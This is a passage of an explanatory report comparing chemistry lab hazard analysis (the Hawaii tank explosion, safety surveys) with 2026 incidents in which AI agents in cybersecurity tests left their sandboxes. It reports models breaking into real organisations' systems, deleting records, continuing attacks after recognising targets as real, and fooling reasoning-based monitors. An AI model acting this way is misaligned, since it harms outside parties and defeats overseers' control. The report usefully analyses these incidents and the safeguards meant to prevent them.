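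Virginia Tech also warns that banding by a chemical's properties does not cover hazards from processes or equipment, such as hotplates and pressure vessels. This exclusion matters because the syringe at UCLA and the pestle at Texas Tech were both equipment, and neither would appear on a data sheet.

Other institutions changed less. St. Norbert College's *Definitions of Hazard Assessment* reproduces the Society's description of level 1, and Kent State University's *Risk Assessment* reprints all four written definitions. Kent State lets each laboratory choose its own method of hazard assessment. It also repeats the instruction that PIs and managers should set their own upper limits, with the same examples, 5 g and 150 mL. A PI there who adopted the examples would still have to decide which one applied to a reaction like Sangji's.

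## Whether laboratories adopted hazard analysis and became safer

In March 2016, ten months after the American Chemical Society published its guide, a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii at Manoa. Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost her lower right arm. The university asked the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate. UCLA had set up the center in 2011, after Sheri Sangji's death. Merlic, Ngai and colleagues (2016), in *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion*, found that nobody had documented a risk analysis for the tank.

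### A tank made for air

The laboratory grew bacteria that live on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide and produce a raw material for bioplastics. The usual feed was 70 per cent hydrogen, 20 per cent oxygen and 10 per cent carbon dioxide. Since 2013 the gases had come from separate cylinders and mixed only briefly on their way to the culture. Surplus gas escaped through a fume hood. Ekins-Coward joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas.

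The PI's original plan kept the oxygen in a separate line. After Ekins-Coward arrived, the two decided to mix all three gases beforehand in a 50-litre steel tank, which would hold enough for three days. Hydrogen is unusually easy to ignite. Under the best conditions for burning, a spark of 0.02 millijoules is enough, while a person can barely feel a spark of 1 millijoule.

The group already premixed the gases in a vessel of one gallon (3.8 litres), so the tank was a scale-up. The amount of gas depends on pressure as well as volume. Treating the mixture as an ideal gas, and measuring pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) above that of the atmosphere, the equivalent volume at atmospheric pressure is:

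Volume of gas = container volume × (pressure + 14.7) ÷ 14.7

The small vessel normally held about 12 to 15 litres of gas at 30 to 45 psi. The tank held about 450 litres at its final pressure of 117.3 psi, roughly 30 to 40 times as much.

The manufacturer's instructions restricted the tank to dry air and warned against storing flammable gases in it. A university technician who replaced its leaking seals assumed the researchers would use it for air. He told investigators he would not have worked on it if he had known about the hydrogen. The paint was a good electrical insulator and nobody had grounded the tank, so static charge could build up on it.

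Ekins-Coward filled the tank 11 times between early February and 16 March, always with an explosive mixture. She and the PI had been raising the share of oxygen because the bacteria used it up. The tenth filling contained about 55 per cent hydrogen, 38 per cent oxygen and 7 per cent carbon dioxide. The composition of the eleventh is unknown. She had just finished adding oxygen and was switching off the digital pressure gauge when the tank exploded. The blast caused about $800,000 in damage, according to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*.

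The Honolulu Fire Department blamed a spark inside the gauge. Merlic and colleagues tested an identical gauge, found no stray current, and concluded that static electricity had passed between Ekins-Coward and the tank when she touched the gauge's metal housing. They had not been able to interview her and first saw the room 13 days after the explosion, so the source of the spark is uncertain. The source matters less than the decision to store the mixture, because so many things could have ignited the mixture that the investigators thought a detonation was bound to happen.

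### Five months of warnings

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2015 | Ekins-Coward asked the PI whether they should keep oxygen below the explosive range, and whether higher levels would be safe to scale up | No recorded answer |
| January 2016 | A safety inspector visited while the tank was in the laboratory | The inspector noted only problems with documents |
| Weeks before the explosion | She got electric shocks from the tank and the small vessel | The PI recommended gloves against static, but people did not wear them regularly |
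| 15 March 2016 | The small vessel made a cracking sound when she pressed the button on its gauge, and she found burnt culture dishes inside | The PI told her not to use that vessel again |

Ekins-Coward had trained in Britain, where researchers routinely write hazard assessments. In the same October notes she asked whether she should write her own or read existing ones for the laboratory. The PI may have answered in conversation, but her later notes and notebooks contain no more safety questions. Before she joined, however, he had asked her in writing about her past safety responsibilities, which the investigators considered good and uncommon practice.

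The 15 March event was a near miss with the same gases and a similar gauge, but nobody connected it with the larger tank. The laboratory did not even keep following the instruction about the small vessel. Investigators later found the vessel in the incubator, under pressure and full of cultures.

The researchers thought the tank was safe because they kept the pressure below its 140 psi limit. They had considered that too much gas might burst the tank, but not that the gas might ignite, and an explosion can raise the pressure inside up to twentyfold. A what-if question about ignition would have exposed the mistake. So would a job hazard analysis that included choosing the tank as a step, provided that someone read the manufacturer's instructions.

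In the second part of the investigation, Merlic and colleagues found that the university had no formal procedure for assessing the risks of work with explosive gases. One laboratory's written procedure for hydrogen was four sentences long and covered tubing, ventilation and open flames, but not static electricity. The laboratory's printed chemical hygiene plan was from 2003, and the committee that was supposed to enforce it had apparently not met in years.

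Neither of the project's funders had asked for a risk analysis. One of them, the US Office of Naval Research, had safety rules for explosives, but they covered hydrogen and oxygen only as liquids.

### What the investigators recommended

Merlic and colleagues thought the explosion resembled the one at Texas Tech so closely that the CSB's main findings applied directly to Hawaii. They recommended the American Chemical Society's guide as a basis for training researchers to recognise hazards and assess risks. For highly hazardous work, they also wanted the university to:

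- write procedures that analyse the hazards step by step and justify the choice of equipment;
- require a written amendment for any change in scale, temperature, pressure, equipment or personnel, and have a committee that includes experts review it;
- allow anyone, including an undergraduate, to call for work to stop after a near miss;
- have researchers report near misses promptly, without fear of punishment;
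- require a safety committee's approval before high-risk experiments start.

The requirement to justify equipment fits this accident most closely, because it would have given someone a reason to look up what the tank was for. The investigators had most confidence in outside review, and thought the accident would have been unlikely if other members of the institute had looked at the plan.

Reviewing every experiment this way would have been impractical because the campus had more than 300 PIs and only two safety office staff who directly supported their research. The investigators therefore asked the new faculty-led safety committee to define which experiments were hazardous enough to need its review, and to include those with explosive gas mixtures.

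Hawaii's workplace safety agency found 15 violations, and the university faced fines of up to $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*. The agency later reduced the fine to just over $69,000, and the university promised to carry out 38 pages of recommendations, according to Washington State University.

### How many researchers assess risk

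The Hawaii case shows that one university had not adopted hazard analysis by 2016. Surveys cover more laboratories, though the largest predates the Society's guide. In 2012 UCLA's safety centre, the publisher of *Nature* and a safety software company surveyed about 2,400 scientists, mostly in the United States and Britain. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reported the early results in 2013. Imke Schröder and colleagues later analysed the American answers separately. *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), a UCLA press release, says their sample included 991 academic, 133 government and 120 industry researchers.

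*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) summarises that study and a small Canadian survey by Ayi and Hon. The most recent figures come from a survey of laboratory heads in chemistry and chemical engineering at five American universities, conducted in 2019 and 2020 and reported in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022).

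| Survey | People who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International survey, 2012 | About 2,400 scientists | About a quarter of Americans and almost two-thirds of Britons used their organisation's approved risk assessment form |
| Schröder and colleagues, American answers from 2012 | 1,244 researchers | 18 per cent in universities, 36 per cent in government and 43 per cent in industry assessed risk |
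| Ayi and Hon | 56 people in Canadian chemistry and biology laboratories | 27 per cent never assessed risk before laboratory work |
| Ezenwa and colleagues, 2019–2020 | 31 laboratory heads | About 70 per cent used a standard safety review for new or modified set-ups |

The figure of 18 per cent probably understates how many academics assessed risk. More than half of the American scientists in the 2012 survey said they assessed risk "informally", which is hard to reconcile with only 18 per cent of academics assessing it at all. If the three percentages from Schröder and colleagues refer to the approved form, their weighted average is about 22 per cent, close to the "quarter" in the early results. Most American academics may therefore have thought about risk without writing anything down. Informal assessment did not prevent the Texas Tech accident, in which the students had decided that hexane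 would protect them.

British researchers used forms more often partly because the law required it. But frequent use does not show how good the assessments were, and the survey did not compare injury rates in the two countries.

The table's figures of 18 and 70 per cent do not show a rise, because Ezenwa and colleagues asked a different question, about safety reviews of new or modified equipment. They also surveyed heads of laboratories, who may have an incomplete view of what happens there. In the 2012 survey, for instance, about 40 per cent of junior scientists said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26 per cent of senior ones.

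The low response rate is a further problem. Ezenwa and colleagues sent the questionnaire to about 150 laboratory heads, and they acknowledge that safety-conscious ones may have been more likely to reply. The 70 per cent of respondents who reported a standard review represent only about 20 laboratories. If none of the other laboratories contacted had one, the true share would be about 13 per cent.

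None of these results measures use of the Society's five methods. All of them are at least six years old, so they cannot show how many researchers analyse hazards in 2026.

### "Safe Science" and new requirements

The National Academies had meanwhile begun examining why researchers did not follow existing safety practices. Dorothy Zolandz, director of their chemistry board, told *Nature* in 2013 that efforts since Sangji's death had lacked an understanding of how to "get people to buy into safety". The board planned to work with behavioural scientists on practical guidance.

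A National Academies committee of experts in chemistry, laboratory safety and university administration wrote *Safe Science* (2014). The committee described an ideal safety culture as one in which everyone, up to the organisation's top leaders, naturally gives safe practices the highest priority. It also asked what academics would need to educate themselves and their students about the risks of their work.

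In the 2012 survey, 36 per cent of senior scientists and only 12 per cent of junior ones, who did most of the bench work, said that safety took precedence over all other laboratory priorities. Both groups' reports were therefore far from the committee's ideal.

Some universities turned these aims into rules or checks on practice. UCLA developed a hazard assessment tool that laboratories must update every year and whenever conditions change. Hawaii created its committee to review highly hazardous experiments. The University of Maryland (2021) surveyed its researchers and compared the results with its "Expectations for Conducting Safe Research".

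UCLA's rule depends on the researcher recognising that conditions have changed. The Hawaii researchers knew they had replaced a small vessel with a large tank, but they regarded the tank as a more convenient gas supply rather than a new hazard.

### Did injuries fall?

UCLA had the strongest reasons to change, and its safety centre had the expertise to study the results. By 2015 it had increased inspections, improved training, strengthened its rules on protective equipment and given lab coats and goggles to thousands of researchers. Its press release on the survey lists these changes but gives no injury rates from before and after, so the list is evidence of UCLA's effort but not of whether its laboratories became safer.

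The release reports a strong association between injuries and the behaviour of PIs. Among junior academic researchers, 72 per cent of those whose PI did not actively support safety had witnessed or experienced three or more major injuries, compared with 36 per cent of those whose PI actively checked on safety. Schröder cautioned that the relationship was not necessarily causal. Someone who has seen several injuries may conclude that the PI does not care about safety. People who have worked in a laboratory for longer have also had more time to see injuries.

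The figures of 72 and 36 per cent are also puzzlingly high, because only 30 per cent of respondents in the complete international survey had witnessed even one major injury. They may be percentages of only those people who reported some injury. The comparison would still favour attentive PIs, but neither figure should be read as the share of all young researchers who have seen three major injuries.

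Elsewhere, universities have used injury records mainly to describe the problem. According to Ezenwa and colleagues, Gosavi and others analysed eight years of incidents at Northwestern University and then launched an initiative to prevent hand injuries. A later count of hand injuries could show whether the initiative worked.

Safety training may not make people work more safely. Ménard and Trant describe a study of undergraduates in which safety sessions improved self-reported knowledge, perception and attitude but not behaviour. In another study, students reported on one another's unsafe habits, and almost all the habits became less common. Peer reporting may work better because it monitors what people do, but both studies were of students rather than researchers trying new experiments.

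Ménard and Trant concluded that, more than ten years after Sangji's death, there was no evidence of sweeping change in how academic chemists approached safety. Their main complaint was that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether laboratories had improved, so their conclusion does not show that laboratories had failed to improve.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

A useful injury rate would be:

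Injury rate = number of injuries ÷ hours worked

There are no national figures for how many American academic laboratories adopted hazard analysis or how often they have accidents. Ménard and Trant found no researcher, university, regulator or professional body that had compiled an annual count of accidents. They cite a CSB total of 120 accidents since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. But the CSB had already given a figure of 120 in 2011, when it counted one death. Laboratories continued to have accidents after 2011, so the total cannot be complete or regularly updated.

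Ménard and Trant found only one multi-institution study of accident patterns, which covered 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. Eighty-one per cent happened in teaching laboratories and 13 per cent in research laboratories. Some involved techniques that chemists have since abandoned, such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, so the study is a poor baseline for judging later reforms.

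Under-reporting makes it even harder to tell whether laboratories became safer. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25 to 38 per cent of laboratory workers had been in an accident or suffered an injury that they did not report to their supervisor. After a successful reform, people may report more. Suppose a university has 100 injuries a year and people report half of them. If a reform reduces the injuries to 80 and people then report three-quarters, the official count rises from 50 to 60.

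Serious accidents are harder to conceal, but they are too rare for most universities to draw conclusions from them. A university that averages four per decade has about a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer in the next ten years even if its laboratories become no safer, assuming accidents occur independently and at the same rate. Administrators could easily credit that decline to a new hazard analysis form.

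The rarity of serious accidents also reduces the motivation to improve safety. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* notes that academic experiments are small and intermittent, so some universities might never have a serious accident and therefore have little reason to review their practices. Individual researchers can also be falsely reassured by their own record. Hendershot, whom Ménard and Trant quote, pointed out that a few thousand hours without an accident are little evidence about the safety of work in which deaths are very rare.

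Universities also tend to introduce several reforms at once. The University of Minnesota and Dow Chemical, for example, combined laboratory tours, posters, e-mails, a clean-up week and training. Even a clear fall in injuries would not have shown which measure caused it. No responsible university would delay goggles after a death to test training separately, so researchers are left with weak evidence.

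A university could create a comparison group by introducing hazard reviews in half of its departments a year before the rest. Serious injuries would be too rare to compare, so it could count how often a review changed the quantity, equipment or procedure, and have observers check whether people followed the new plan. The study would measure how safely people worked rather than how many were injured, but it could produce an answer within a year or two.

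### The objection to paperwork

Many researchers doubt that more paperwork would improve safety. "More paperwork does not equal a safer lab," one wrote in the 2012 survey, adding that it could make a laboratory less safe. Two-fifths of respondents thought safety training focused on complying with regulations rather than improving safety, and nearly one-fifth said that safety rules had reduced their laboratory's productivity. Respondents ranked "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the biggest barriers to improvement.

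Neal Langerman, a safety consultant, replied that these respondents were "wrong" and were repeating an urban myth. His reply is too dismissive. The inspector in Hawaii checked documents and missed an explosive tank, and UCLA's inspector followed a checklist that did not cover the next experiment. The construction managers who complained of "pencil-whipped" hazard analyses had seen the same problem. Filling in a form without thinking also takes time from real precautions.

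But two-thirds of the respondents in the same survey thought inspections improved safety, so hostility to safety procedures was not general. The Hawaii explosion also provides a better reply than Langerman's. Ekins-Coward had asked the right question about scale-up, and a required assessment would have been useful because another person would have had to answer that question before the work could begin.

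The objection therefore applies more to general forms that researchers file once a year than to a short written plan for a particular dangerous experiment. A university can limit the burden by requiring such plans only for experiments above a set level of hazard. It can also check whether reviewers ever ask for changes. If they approve every plan as submitted, the researchers who complain about pointless paperwork may be right.

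Giving researchers more safety information is unlikely to help on its own. Ménard and Trant cite a study in which half of the respondents did not look for or use safety information when they developed a procedure, although 80 per cent thought the available information was adequate. Reviewers could ask for evidence that the researcher had consulted safety information, such as the tank manufacturer's instructions in the Hawaii case.

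### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The CSB was still operating in the first half of 2026. It had just over 40 employees in January, according to TribLive. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported that Congress had approved $14 million to fund the agency until 30 September 2026. The bill had become law by mid-February, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026).

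The White House then proposed to end the agency's funding from October. In May, OPB (2026) described this as President Trump's sixth attempt to defund it. Congress had rejected the earlier attempts, but OPB's report came too early to show whether the agency received money for the year that began on 1 October. If it closed, universities would lose an investigator that had examined supervision, funding and regulation as well as the immediate cause of an accident. Hawaii obtained a similar investigation by hiring the University of California's centre, but a university does not have to commission one or give the investigators everything they need. Hawaii's lawyers, for example, did not allow destructive tests on the remains of the tank.

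Universities do not have to report most laboratory accidents to a national body. Ménard and Trant wrote in 2020 that the CSB's total included only accidents with consequences severe enough that universities had to report them, and warned that regulators might never hear of a major incident or near miss in which nobody was seriously hurt. The cracking sound in Hawaii on 15 March 2016 injured nobody, so people outside the laboratory would probably never have learned of it if the larger tank had not exploded the next day.

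## AI experiments that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, several organisations that test AI systems had accidents in which experiments that should have stayed on closed networks affected real companies and people. AI experiments include training runs, capability tests and other research trials.

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, usually before its developer releases it. Many tests now involve agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running programs and using other software. In a common cybersecurity test, called capture the flag, the agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. Testers often switch off the filters that block such behaviour in released products, so that they can measure the system's full ability. They are therefore telling a system of unknown skill to carry out an attack,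 with fewer safeguards than usual. A closed environment, or sandbox, is supposed to keep the attack away from real computers.

### Isolation that nobody had verified

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had left their closed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar events. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in tests dating back to April.

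An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies thought this was true, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the companies and accepts that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. Its follow-up of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), adds that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

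Nobody noticed the April breach for about three months. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions). The runs that led to breaches each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring would probably have given someone time to intervene. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

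The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a breach, but might have noticed the open connection in other runs.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of tests, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

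Anthropic first reported that the most serious breach exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, it added that the model had deleted records. Another incident affected 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company.

The largest revision was to the explanation of the cause. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because in their written reasoning the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped after concluding that its target was real. But when researchers re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. They also gave Mythos 5, the model in the incident that affected 15 systems, clearer evidence that the internet was real. It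 still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. More accurate instructions might therefore not have prevented every breach. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the lack of a check before the tests is still the clearest failure.

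### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with seven models and two simulated networks, one of them new. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

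In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and accounted for 17 of the actions. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for two. There were 43 Mythos 5 runs in all, so about one in five included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, ten closely watched pilot runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. This estimate treats the runs as independent, but they were not entirely independent because some agents used material that an earlier one had left online.

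AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

The risk review that AISI describes predated these models. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Change control exists to prevent this kind of lapse. AISI already used detailed network restrictions in all its other evaluations, so only the tests that asked agents to attack computers had looser restrictions.

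In some runs, an error in the task instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions, but some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July, so AISI may not have known that Mythos 5 had already caused an incident elsewhere. An earlier private warning could have given AISI a reason to reconsider the open connection.

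### The Chemical Safety Board's questions

At Texas Tech, the CSB asked whether there was a written limit, whether anyone checked it, whether people recorded near misses and who could stop the work. The table applies these questions to the tests as they were before the incidents were discovered.

| Question | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a written limit? | The instructions stated that there was no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope | The agents had a task but no specific list of forbidden actions online |
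| Did anyone check it? | Neither company had verified the isolation | General security monitoring covered the systems, but nobody had built monitoring for this test |
| Did people record near misses? | Anthropic had published milder examples of the same behaviour | AISI began auditing past tests for similar behaviour after the incident |
| Who could stop the work? | Anthropic, which stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | AISI staff, who ended every run within an hour of the alert |

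Neither organisation had given its agents a usable limit. The instruction "You have no internet access" only described the environment, so it gave the model no rule to follow once the description proved false. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists the lack of explicit prohibitions among five possible contributing factors. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The professors at Texas Tech had similarly assumed that their students knew the limit on explosives.

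Anthropic recorded earlier warnings better than it acted on them. Before the incidents, the documents it publishes with its models had described reckless actions and biased reasoning. But the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After July, it reviewed recent tests of unreleased models on its own systems and found several faulty sandbox configurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. The company might have found at least some of these near misses earlier if it had looked for them routinely.

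Both organisations stopped their tests quickly once they knew something was wrong, but AISI took up to three days to find out and Anthropic took months. In the January incident, the agent also had no way to end the test, and Anthropic reports that the agent broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

### What Anthropic now requires before a test

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. By 31 August it had restarted both under new rules, which it also asked outside testers to accept. Before a test, the people running it should now:

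- verify that the sandbox is sealed and, by default, has no internet access;
- have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- write down the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment.

During the test, a monitor set up with these boundaries should alert a person and end the run if the agent crosses them. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

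These rules address the failures in both cases, including AISI's faulty task. But Anthropic describes them as commitments by its partners, and a commitment to verify a sandbox doesn't prove that anyone has verified it. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers.

Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. It also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A laboratory that used only these after-the-event monitors could have recorded the whole breach and still classified it as harmless.

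Anthropic had already been reviewing its training more strictly than its tests. Much of an AI agent's training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. In April, the company froze changes to its RL tasks and their software environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairs. Every repaired environment needed a new certification.

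This review took place before an experiment and months before the disclosures. It did not cover tests that outside companies ran, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some remained paused pending manual review.

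### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

Before its July incident, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards during development for any model that reached "Critical" capability, the highest level, whether or not the company planned to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. But OpenAI did not determine until 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A rule that applies only at the highest level gives little protection if an earlier test can cause an accident.

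After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. It restored a restricted way to execute code, then assessed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning training of models intended for release. When OpenAI published that account on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

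In September, OpenAI proposed a more formal review based on safety cases, which safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the argument, a safety case for one model on a sealed network would not automatically cover a stronger model, or the same model with an open connection.

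OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea to training instead of deployment. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

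According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the safety case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to find problems early, but could also give them a reason to play down an incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would keep agents' transcripts in a form that nobody could alter later, which would partly guard against this.

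The next table separates what OpenAI says it already does from what it has proposed. All entries come from the company's own statements or news reports of them.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of all RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Required by August |
| Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | In use by August |
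| Safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues | Proposed in September; OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases |
| A veto for each senior reviewer | Proposed in September; IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun to put the proposals into effect |
| An automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Same as above |
| A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to release | Described as current practice in November |
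| No live internet access during frontier training | Described in November as the responsible approach, with networks rebuilt to enforce it |

The November entries come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, so OpenAI has some discretion over what the group sees. The company also says it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety standards. This delay is better evidence of a working review than a published procedure is.

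According to The Indian Express, the September guidelines cover only RL training and exclude the internal and external use of a finished model. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened in capability tests, so a rule limited to training would not have applied to them. OpenAI's August monitoring requirement does include tests. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, so a competitor could save a substantial amount of computing power by not monitoring.

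OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November, for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

### Outside checks

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them, including AISI, which is independent of the developers but was investigating its own test.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the main outside investigator. It had reviewed OpenAI's July incident by early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic later signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement also allows employees to share confidential information. AISI said it also intended to commission a METR review. Terms like Anthropic's could produce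 a thorough investigation, but METR can begin only if the organisation being investigated agrees. The same was true of the University of California team that investigated the Hawaii explosion.

The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned Anthropic's account in a letter. It pointed out that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have found the breaches. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic called its review "proactive" but wrote in its own report that it began the review in response to OpenAI's incident.

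The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, its ten practices include limiting an agent's access to what the task needs, testing the controls before use, and starting or resuming a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Under the guidance, developers should also work with independent auditors and share near misses with the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms that the guidance is voluntary, so a developer may still keep a near miss to itself unless a law requires a report.

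On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, described in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably, before building systems beyond each threshold. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September.

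The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

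## Applying the chemistry methods to AI experiments

OpenAI's proposed limits concern which AI systems a company may build. The chemistry methods address the narrower decision of whether a group should run a particular experiment as planned. Applying them all to one invented example makes them easier to compare.

### An invented experiment

The following experiment and its numbers are fictional. A research group wants to know how often a new AI model can break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden file. It starts 10 agents in a closed network on a machine in its own office. Each agent has its own copy of the server and can run commands, write programs, and save files in a shared folder. The runs last four hours, and a researcher watches them. Three agents find the file.

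Three successes out of ten give a poor estimate of the true rate, which could easily be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The group therefore plans to repeat the test with 1,000 agents.

As at Texas Tech, scaling up changes more than the quantity. The office machine cannot hold 1,000 servers, so the group has to rent computers from a cloud provider and rebuild the closed network. One researcher cannot watch 1,000 agents. If reading the record of one run takes ten minutes, the first test needs less than two hours of reading and the second needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

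The shared folder also becomes more important with more agents, because ten agents form 45 pairs that could exchange files, while 1,000 form 499,500. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that systems with several agents can add communication failures and "emergent collective behavior", behaviour that arises from the group rather than from any one agent.

### Two rows of a job hazard analysis

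The table covers the two setup steps. Several of the controls resemble the rules that Anthropic adopted after its incidents.

| Work step | Hazards | Risk level | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the closed network and the practice servers | A forgotten route leads to the internet, and an agent attacks a real computer | High | Remove outside connections; have someone who did not build the network try to reach outside addresses from within it; add a second barrier; repeat the check before every test |
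| 2. Give the agents their tools, accounts and instructions | A password also works on real systems; the task has no solution, so agents look for forbidden ones | High | Create accounts that exist only in the test; solve the task by hand first; list the permitted targets; let agents give up; set an alarm that ends a run at the boundary |

The hierarchy of controls helps rank these entries. Removing the outside connections is an engineering control. The list of permitted targets is an administrative control, so it works only if the agents follow it. Protective equipment has no obvious counterpart, because the people whose computers an agent might attack do not know the test is happening.

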